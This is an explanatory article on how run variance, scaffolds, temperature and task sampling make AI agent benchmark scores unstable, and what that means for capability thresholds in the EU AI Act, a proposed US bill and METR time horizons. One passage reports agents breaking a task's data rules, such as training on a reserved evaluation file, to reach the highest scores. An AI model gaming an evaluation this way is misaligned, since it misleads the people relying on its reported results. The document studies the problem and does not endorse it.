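# Run-to-run and setup variance in AI agent scores used as legal triggers

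## Agent test scores and the laws that could turn on them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files and calling other programs. It can work for hundreds of steps without human intervention. Developers, research groups and government institutes test agents by giving them tasks and grading the results. They usually report a single figure, such as the share of tasks the agent solved.

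Laws on powerful AI need a way to identify powerful models, and a test score is an obvious candidate. A capability trigger is a legal rule that imposes duties when a model's measured ability reaches a stated level, called the cut-off. The official decision that a model falls in the regulated class is called its designation.

An agent's score also depends on the software used to test it, and can change from one run to the next. Suppose a law put the cut-off at 60% of some set of tasks. The same model might score 58% in one test and 63% in another, because the testers used different software or just ran the test again. Whether its developer owed the duties would then depend on which result the authority had on file. How serious this is depends on how large such differences are and on what the law measures.

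### How one task becomes a score

An agentic evaluation is a test in which a model takes many steps with tools in an environment, and a person or program grades the result. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used example, has 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. To give an invented example of such a task, a calendar library returns the wrong date when the user's time zone is ahead of the server's.

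The tester loads the project, as it was before its maintainers fixed the bug, onto an isolated virtual computer. The tester decides how much memory that computer has, which programs are installed and whether it can reach the internet. The tester also writes the prompt, which consists of the bug report and some instructions. One tester only tells the agent to fix the bug, while another also advises it to reproduce the bug first and check the fix before submitting it.

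A language model only produces text. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, turns that text into action. It gives the model tools, manages its context (the text available to it at a given moment) and determines when it stops. For example, the model may write a command to search the code for time zones. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, and the model writes its next command. When the exchange becomes too long for the context, one scaffold may cut the oldest output while another has the model summarise it, so the two may preserve different details.

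For each token (a word or piece of a word) an agent writes, the model assigns a probability to every possible choice and the software draws one at random. A parameter called temperature controls how far the draw departs from the most likely token. Even at temperature zero, small numerical differences between computations can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. One unlucky draw rarely matters by itself, but agents build on their own earlier steps. If the agent opens the date parser on one attempt and the time-zone table on another, it reads different output from then on, and the two attempts may never converge.

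The attempt ends when the agent submits a repair or reaches a limit on steps, tokens, time or money. An agent that needs 60 steps fails under a limit of 50. To grade the attempt, the tester applies the agent's changes to a clean copy of the project and runs tests that the agent has not seen. Tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and a selection of tests that passed before must still pass. The attempt scores 1 if it meets both conditions and 0 otherwise, with no partial credit. The tests can also be faulty, for instance if they require a function name that was not in the bug report.

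Everything the tester chooses makes up the setup: prompt, scaffold, tools, computing resources, budget and scoring rules. A run is one complete pass of an agent through a set of tasks. The usual summary figure is pass@1, the probability that the agent solves a task in one attempt, averaged over tasks. If pₜ is that probability for task t, and there are T tasks, then

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

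Nobody observes pₜ directly. Each task in a run is scored 1 or 0, and the share of 1s estimates pass@1. An agent that would repair the calendar bug seven times in ten still gets either a 1 or a 0 for that task in a single run. Differences between runs with an identical setup are run variance, and averaging over more runs reduces their influence. More runs do not reduce setup effects, which are changes in score caused by changing the setup while keeping the same model. They also do not reduce task-sampling error, the uncertainty that arises because the test includes only some of the tasks it is meant to represent.

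### The European route to designation

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains something close to a capability trigger. It places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and requires stricter testing and oversight for the subset of models "with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, warns that applying the label too broadly would burden smaller firms disproportionately, while applying it too narrowly would leave real dangers unaddressed.

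The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online copy of the provision as of 27 July 2026, sets out two ways a model can enter the class. Under point (a) of the first paragraph, a model qualifies if it has high impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Under point (b), the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), skips from Article 50 to Article 56, so it does not change this text.

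Point (a) sets no numerical threshold, but the second paragraph of Article 51 sets one for the amount of computation used in training. A model is presumed to have high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The provider can contest the presumption, and a model below the threshold may still qualify under either point.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model has high-impact capabilities if it equals or surpasses what the most advanced models of its kind have shown they can do. The standard therefore moves whenever the best models improve. Under the same recital, training compute is one of several approximations of capability and should be supplemented with benchmarks and indicators. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and supplement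 the benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when the state of the art makes this necessary. A numerical benchmark cut-off could therefore enter EU law without a new statute.

A change to the EU's criteria for systemic risk does not look imminent. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the matters set aside. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed even to a new compute threshold, although tens of models would probably exceed the existing one within months.

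For decisions under point (b), the Commission must consider the seven criteria of Annex XIII: the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and evaluations, the reach among business users, and the number of end-users. Agent scores fit under the fifth. In Holistic AI's *Annex XIII*, a copy the company says it checked against the official consolidated text, this criterion includes the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". The official text of Recital 111 has nearly the same phrase.

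That wording treats tools as a feature of the model, but testers supply them in a test and customers often supply them in use. Two testers could accurately report different levels of autonomy for the same model because only one gave it a web browser. The annex also assigns no weights to its criteria, and Recital 111 provides for an overall assessment, so an agent score can support a designation but does not decide it alone.

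### A proposed cut-off built from benchmarks

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked out how an authority might express point (a) as a number. They wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and their paper carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

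They suggest a basket of six public benchmarks. Four require no agent:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions with ten options across many subjects
- GPQA-diamond, questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest tier of a mathematics set
- HumanEval, short programming exercises

The other two are agent tests. The first is SWE-bench Verified, cut from 500 tasks to 50 to save money, so each task is worth two percentage points. The second is a "lite" version of MLE-bench, in which the agent does machine-learning engineering.

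To combine the scores they use principal component analysis. Imagine each model as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the cloud of points is long and thin. The analysis finds the line along which the cloud stretches furthest, and a model's position on that line, the first principal component, replaces its separate scores with one number. In symbols, xᵢ is the model's score on benchmark i, mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and the spread of that benchmark's scores across all models, and cᵢ is the benchmark's share in the direction of the line:

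Score = Σᵢ cᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

With 33 models and the first four benchmarks, this becomes

Score = 2.60x₁ + 3.27x₂ + 2.30x₃ + 1.98x₄ − 5.25

where x₁ is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, x₂ on GPQA-diamond, x₃ on MATH-level-5 and x₄ on HumanEval, each between 0 and 1. The line accounts for 69% of the variance among the models. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that the four benchmarks end up with almost equal influence, and they offer a plain average as a simpler substitute.

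The cut-off is the score of a chosen reference model. The paper's example uses GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that scores 0.99 and ranks ninth. The paper calls this choice arbitrary and suggests that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. If the reference were o1-preview, the early version of o1 in the paper's table, the cut-off would be 2.79, and two of the 33 models would reach it instead of nine.

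Neighbouring models in the table can also have very close scores. Mistral Large, in tenth place, scores 0.94. By the equation, it would match GPT-4o if it gained about 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, or roughly three of the benchmark's 198 questions.

This example includes neither agent test, so the published equation has no term for agent ability. To find the weight such a term would get, someone would have to run the agent tests on a broad range of models and repeat the analysis.

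The measurement rules are also much tighter for the four simpler benchmarks. On these, the model should reason in writing before it answers, see no worked examples in the prompt, and run at temperature 1. MMLU-Pro is run once, and the score on each of the other three is the average of three runs. For the agent tests, the proposal asks for a scaffold with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, and suggests that the regulator could supply a standard implementation. It doesn't specify a number of runs, a token budget or a time limit. The argument for this lighter treatment is that the regulator needs only relative differences between models, so the best possible scaffold is unnecessary. That is true if an ordinary scaffold lowers every model's score about equally, which is an empirical question.

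DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came 31st of 33 in the table because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. DeepSeek-V3, the model its developer built it from, came fifth. Hobbhahn and colleagues report the failure and describe their table as a proof of concept. Still, the token limit alone was enough to put a strong reasoning model below Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and this happened on question sets, which have far less to configure than agent tests.

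The proposal tests models in tiers so that weak ones do not have to take every test. Its percentages are again illustrative. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is excluded immediately. The second tier sets thresholds of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5, and only models that pass it take the remaining tests, including the agent tests, and receive a combined score. DeepSeek-R1, with its faulty 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, would have been excluded at the first tier. The wording of the second tier leaves unclear whether a model is excluded for missing either threshold or only for missing both. Claude 3 Opus scored 44.4% on GPQA-diamond and 37.7% on MATH-level-5, so its result at this tier depends on the reading, although its combined score on the four benchmarks would have kept it below the cut-off anyway.

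To test how well the method stands up to noise, Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the scores and compared the rankings before and after. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.97. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so about nine pairs changed places. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, which seems fair for the ranking as a whole. But an authority needs to know whether the few models near the line stay on the same side of it, and those models barely affect a statistic calculated over all 528 pairs.

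Under the proposal, the authority would revise the benchmarks, cut-off and measurement rules every six months. A benchmark would leave the basket once the three best models scored within one percentage point of its ceiling. Because the cut-off is meant to rise with the most advanced models, a model could drop out of the class without changing.

Vanschoren's companion study would supplement the capability trigger with safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful outputs and behaviour. He argues that general ability does not always match danger, since a model with middling scores may still give useful help with a cyberattack. To limit costs, only models that pass a capability threshold or that their providers intend for high-risk fields would undergo the more rigorous safety tests. A model wrongly scored below the threshold might therefore also miss the safety tests that would have caught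 it.

### Triggers that count training compute

American bills have mostly avoided the problem by using training compute, revenue and spending as triggers instead of agent scores. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, was introduced by Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. It would apply to models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Among developers of these models, the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* defines a "large" developer as one that has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the amounts are $5 billion and $10 billion. An earlier bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill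 before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

A compute count is more stable than a test score because it comes from the developer's training records, and no prompt, scaffold or unlucky run can change it afterwards. But it is only an indirect measure of ability, which is what the law is meant to address. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that ability also depends heavily on the quality of the training data, which a count of operations misses. The count also becomes a worse guide to ability as developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, the regulator could raise the compute threshold but never lower it, so covering a capable model trained with compute below the threshold would take a new statute.

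Capability tests do matter once the bill covers a developer. A large developer would have to publish a framework with "risk thresholds" and assess each frontier model against them. The developer would choose these thresholds, subject to the regulator's minimum requirements, and could well define them as agent scores. The thresholds would not affect which models the law covers.

| Cut-off | Status | Could an agent score decide it? |
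|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ training operations, AI Act Article 51(2) | Enacted | No |
| High impact capabilities, Article 51(1)(a) | Enacted, without a number | Possibly, as one benchmark among others |
| Equivalent capabilities or impact, Article 51(1)(b) and Annex XIII | Enacted, without a number | In part, within an overall assessment |
| Combined benchmark score of 0.99, Hobbhahn and colleagues | Proposed, as an illustration | Only after the agent tests join the equation |
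| More than 10²⁶ training operations, FRONTIER Act bill | Proposed, in committee | No |
| A stated time horizon or success rate on agent tasks | Hypothetical | Yes |

The last row is hypothetical because no law in force appears to use an autonomy score as a cut-off, including a time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate). Neither the FRONTIER Act bill's definition of a covered model nor the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues contains such a cut-off. The bill addresses autonomy only in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention". The AI Act lists autonomy as a criterion but gives no unit for measuring it. To base a designation on a model's level of autonomy, the Commission would first have to choose a test, along with a scaffold,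 a set of tools, a budget and a number of runs.

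## Randomness between identical runs

The number of runs matters because an agent rarely gets the same score twice on the same test, even with the same setup. On SWE-bench Verified, scores from two identical runs can differ by several percentage points.

### Why identical setups give different results

Above temperature zero, the random draw of tokens is enough to make two attempts diverge. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but small numerical differences remain, mainly from rounding.

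Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model computes each token's probability from an enormous number of such sums, so rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens is more probable.

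*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes differences between identical runs mainly to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The software splits up sums differently for small and large batches to keep the graphics chip busy, and the order of addition affects rounding. A tester's request shares its batch with whatever other requests arrive at that moment, so the rounding depends on how busy the server is. Another common explanation is that the order of addition depends on which of the chip's cores finishes first, but the company's engineers reject this as the main cause. They repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results every time, while changing the batch size changed the results. Engineers can keep the order of addition fixed for every batch size, which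 slows the software somewhat, but a tester who uses a model on someone else's servers can't make that change.

The environment also adds variation. A command may finish just within the time limit on one attempt and just miss it on the next, or a web search may return different pages.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the first token at which two attempts at the same task differ. For DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, the median was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. Both are very early, since attempts usually run to many thousands of tokens.

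In one of their examples, the agent has to add a method to Paginator, a class in the web framework Django that divides lists into pages. Two attempts by the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first attempt, the agent guessed which file to search and found the right one, but it inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the code. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task. The example shows that an agent can reach a different outcome without any change to the model or setup. It doesn't prove that the change of wording caused the failure, since the attempts went on to differ in many other ways.

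### Sixty thousand attempts at SWE-bench Verified

To measure the effect on scores, Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models with two scaffolds at two temperatures each, for twelve configurations. Each configuration attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B trained further for agentic coding) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. One scaffold was nano-agent, a minimal one that the researchers wrote. The other was R2E-Gym, which has more features and which DeepSWE-preview's developers used to train that model.

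The table gives the mean score over ten runs, in percent, and the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run falls from the mean.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
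| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, a gap that would tend to grow with more runs. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs picked at random would differ by about 1.7 points on average. That is still enough to make a new version of an agent look better than the old one when nothing has improved.

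Temperature zero didn't reduce the spread in any configuration, and it increased the spread in several. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score with nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%, but barely changed Devstral-2's score. A tester who chose temperature zero to make results repeatable wouldn't get a steadier score, and might seriously understate what the model can do at its recommended setting.

All three are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and none was among the strongest available in 2026. Their spread may differ from that of the models a capability trigger would target.

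### Solving a task once and solving it every time

A score of 34.4% could mean that the agent always solves about a third of the tasks and never solves the rest. It could also mean that it has roughly a one-in-three chance on every task. Two further measures help to tell these apart. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks. If an agent made m attempts at each of N tasks and succeeded cᵢ times on task i, the estimates are

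pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ [C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. Take the calendar bug from earlier, and suppose the agent repaired it in seven of ten attempts. Any five of those attempts must include a success, because only three failed, so the task adds 1 to the sum for pass@5. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts, 21 contain only successes, so it adds 21/252, or about 0.08, to the sum for pass^5.

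At temperature 1.0, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt (pass@1). In a typical set of five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5). It solved 37.4% on some attempts but not others, and never solved the remaining 47.1%. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, but about 27% of tasks still had mixed results.

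The appropriate measure depends on the use. Pass@5 suits someone who can try repeatedly and recognise a success, such as an attacker probing a computer system, while pass^5 suits a business that needs the agent to work every time. A law that set a cut-off of 60% would have to name the measure, because Devstral-2 scores above 60% on two of the three measures and below it on the third.

### Variance comes from borderline tasks

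All of the variance between identical runs comes from tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the variance of a single attempt is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails.

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found this pattern in their benchmark for coding assistants. The benchmark has 16 scenarios, each played once with a neutral simulated user and once with a rude one, for 32 test points. They ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, five times under the same setup. It passed the objective checks on 15 points in all five runs and failed them on one point every time. The result changed between runs on the other 16. They had picked a mid-range model to expose such instability, so half is probably higher than typical.

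Their overall quality index looks much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. The index averages the pass rate with five scores from an AI judge, but the pass rate alone accounts for 60.5% of the variation in the index. A composite score can hide how often the agent's work passes on one run and fails on the next.

The share of borderline tasks also depends on the scaffold. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) tested nine combinations of scaffold and open-weight model, running each three times on 65 tasks. Depending on the combination, 23.1% to 50.8% of tasks scored zero on one run and above zero on another. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 1.0 to 5.9 points, and the combinations at both extremes used a GLM model.

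Long tasks can be borderline even when the agent is reliable at each stage. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in web applications, most of which take more than 100 steps. A program checks each task at many points, and the task counts as complete only if every check passes. If an agent passes each of 12 independent checks with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹², which is 7% for p = 0.80, 54% for p = 0.95 and 89% for p = 0.99. A modest gain in reliability at each check can therefore take an agent from rarely completing a task to completing it about half the time, and a further gain can make success very likely.

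The checks in a real task aren't independent. In one SaaS-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 registered a client as a person instead of a company. The invoices and payments it created later were therefore attached to the wrong customer, and it lost 10 of the task's 33 points from that one mistake. A mistake like this can make two attempts at the same task score very differently.

Shi and colleagues gave four models repeated attempts but didn't report which tasks were borderline. Taking the best of three attempts raised the average partial-credit score by about 8 points. The share of tasks completed in full could vary far less, because even the best model completed only 3.8% of them.

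### What more runs cannot fix

Repeating the test averages out luck in the agent's attempts but not in the choice of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the general rule that total variance is the sum of the variance from the data and from the model's outputs. Each part has a simple form when an agent test scores every task 1 or 0.

Suppose the tester draws N tasks at random from a large pool and the agent attempts each one m times. An attempt at task i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Averaging m independent attempts divides that by m, and averaging over N tasks divides it by N as well. This is the contribution of run variance. But the tasks also differ in difficulty, so the average of pᵢ over the chosen tasks will differ somewhat from the average over the pool. Its variance is the variance of pᵢ divided by N, however many attempts the agent makes. Together,

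Var(score) = Var(pᵢ)/N + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(Nm)

where E means the average over the pool. The first term is task-sampling error and the second is run variance. Only the second contains m.

DeepSWE-preview's results with R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0 give values for both terms. The standard deviation between runs on the same 500 tasks was 1.5 points, so E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] is about 0.015² × 500 = 0.11. Var(pᵢ) and E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the mean score. Here the sum is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23, which leaves about 0.11 for Var(pᵢ). The next table uses the unrounded values and gives standard deviations in percentage points. It assumes that a 30-task test has the same mix of easy and hard tasks.

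| Tasks | Runs | From run variance | From task sampling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| 30 | 10 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 6.2 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard deviations either way, which is roughly 17 points for one run on 30 tasks and still about 12 after 100 runs. A tester who can make 300 attempts would get a much more precise score from one attempt at each of 300 tasks, with a combined standard deviation of 2.7 points, than from ten attempts at each of 30.

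These figures are approximate because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Tasks from the same software project may also be easy or hard together, in which case 500 tasks carry less information than 500 independent ones would.

The first term matters only if the score is meant to describe ability beyond the test. If a law defined its cut-off as a pass rate on 500 named tasks, those tasks would be the whole pool, and only run variance would remain. But the law would then regulate only performance on those tasks. The AI Act refers to a model's capabilities in general, so a benchmark score used under it would be subject to both errors.

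### Repeated runs of newer models

Several 2026 benchmarks include repeated runs of leading commercial models, though usually only three or five. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports the steadiest result, from five runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 desktop-computer tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. Astra fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. Allowing five attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks solved only from 87.2% (pass@1) to 88.0% (pass@5).

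By the formula above, the standard deviation of Astra's pass rate is about 1.1 points from run-to-run variation and about 4.6 points from task sampling. Another fifty tasks of the same kind could easily move the score more than another five runs would.

The reported standard deviation for Astra is 1.79 points on a version of the score that gives partial credit. That score was the same in every run on 48 of the 50 tasks. The other two tasks would produce the reported figure if both failed in the same run. The formula assumes that tasks fail independently, but a network fault or an overloaded server can make several fail at once, so whole runs can vary more than the formula predicts. One bad run in five is too little evidence to tell whether this happened here.

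In other benchmarks, too, average scores vary less between runs than scores on individual tasks. *PLE* (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 three times on a set of engineering problems with each of seven scaffolds. The standard deviation of the average score between runs was 0.3 to 1.8 points, depending on the scaffold. On an individual task, the best and worst of the three attempts were 15.4 points apart on average, and the gap was at least 30 points in 105 of the 595 combinations of task and scaffold.

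Run-to-run variance differs between models, even those from the same developer. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of coding agents on web applications, the standard deviation over three runs, converted to a 100-point scale, was 0.7 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.3 for the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. It was 0.4 points for Anthropic's Fable 5 and about 2.5 for its Opus 4.8. Estimates from three runs are rough, but these suggest that a regulator couldn't measure run variance once and apply the figure to every model.

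Large gaps between models are still clear despite this noise. In *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a test of physics code for graphics chips, a Claude Opus agent reached the required speed on 64% to 66% of tasks over three runs, while a GPT agent did so on 38% to 42%.

Small score gaps between top models are often not statistically significant. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 programming tasks, and Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra, 67.3% to 63.7%, was not significant. In a single run on the 32 tasks of *Accelerate Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Opus 5.5 by 8.0 points, with a 95% interval of 0.0 to 17.3. The interval excluded zero for only 64 of the 120 pairs of agents.

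### How many runs a comparison needs

Jarmak (2026) reports in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that one configuration of a coding agent beat another by 0.054, on a scale from 0 to 1, across five tasks. The whole lead came from a gap of 0.300 on one task. When she ran both configurations three more times, that gap disappeared and the overall lead fell to 0.0035.

A power calculation, done before the test, estimates how many runs are enough to avoid this. Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard formula for comparing two agents:

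n ≥ 2 × [(z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ]²

Here n is the number of runs for each agent, σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference the tester wants to detect. Setting z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. With σ = 1.5 points, each agent needs about 9 runs to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 to detect a difference of 1 point, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Raising the chance of detecting a 2-point difference from 80% to 95% takes 15 runs for each agent.

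Comparing an agent with a fixed number takes fewer runs because only the agent's score is uncertain. The factor of 2 drops out, and about 5 runs are enough to detect a 2-point difference and 18 to detect a 1-point difference. All of these figures apply to the same 500 tasks. On 30 tasks of similar difficulty, σ would be about four times as large, and detecting a 2-point difference between two agents would take almost 150 runs of each.

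The cut-off proposed by Hobbhahn and colleagues is a reference model's score, so it would also vary between runs unless the authority fixed the number in advance. But if the tested model and the reference model attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and much of the task-sampling error cancels out of the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that in such comparisons, noise from the models' outputs was typically larger than noise from the choice of questions. Extra runs are therefore more useful when an authority compares two models than when it estimates one model's general ability.

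When a test has only one task, random variation between runs can't average out across tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each resulting program by the probability that it ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. They paired three scaffolds with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores.

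When they compared two scaffolds on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling scaffolds apart on this task would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. The larger model scored clearly higher on average than the smaller one, but with only one run of each, the smaller model would still have scored higher 28% of the time.

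In ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on a file reserved for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs, so a tester who reported only the best run would have reported one that broke the rules.

The runs were also not quite identical. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the scaffold versions and model names, but they reached the models through hosting services, which can change the software behind a model's name at any time. An authority that repeats a developer's test several months later and gets a different score might not be able to tell whether the cause was chance or a change in the service.

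## Turning pass rates into a time horizon

A score of 60% means little to someone who doesn't know the tasks. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed a more intuitive unit, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is usually stated for a success rate of 50%. The time horizon is probably the most likely unit for a legal cut-off on autonomy, because legislators can discuss "16 hours" without knowing what is in the test. But METR calculates the hours from pass rates, and small errors in the pass rates become large errors in the hours.

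A time horizon is also easy to misread. It measures how difficult a task the model can handle. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) stresses that it is not the length of time an AI can work independently. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. A law concerned with how long a model can act without supervision would need a different measure.

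### From human working time to a curve

For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds. One of the longest, at about 30 hours, is repairing the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

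METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person succeeds in 2 hours and another in 8, the human time is 4 hours, the square root of 2 × 8. These times are probably longer than an expert would need on a familiar project, because the professionals have never seen the code before.

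*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then chooses a scaffold for the agent using a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent six to eight times on each task in the main suite. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR also searches the attempts for cheating, first with AI models and keyword searches, then with human reviewers.

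Each task now has a human time and a success rate, and METR fits a curve through these points. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the equation, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here p(t) is the probability that the agent completes a task with human time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and the slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

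Solving the equation for t gives the time horizon at any success rate q:

t(q) = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

For q = 0.8, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes in March 2026, and METR's figures imply an 80% time horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so the slope β is about 0.6. This model's success rate falls from 80% to 50% when tasks become about ten times as long. A law with a cut-off in hours would therefore have to state the success rate too.

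As on SWE-bench Verified, only some of the tasks are borderline. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How a few points become several hours

Because the curve falls so slowly, a small vertical shift moves the point where it crosses 50% a long way sideways. If an agent succeeds with probability p on tasks of length t, its time horizon is

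h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The table applies this to 12-hour tasks. The slope of 0.6 is the one derived above for Opus 4.6, and 0.84 comes from METR's figures for a version of the model that gives every AI the same slope.

| Success rate on 12-hour tasks | Horizon if slope is 0.6 | Horizon if slope is 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.1 hours | 7.4 hours |
| 45% | 8.6 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 50% | 12.0 hours | 12.0 hours |
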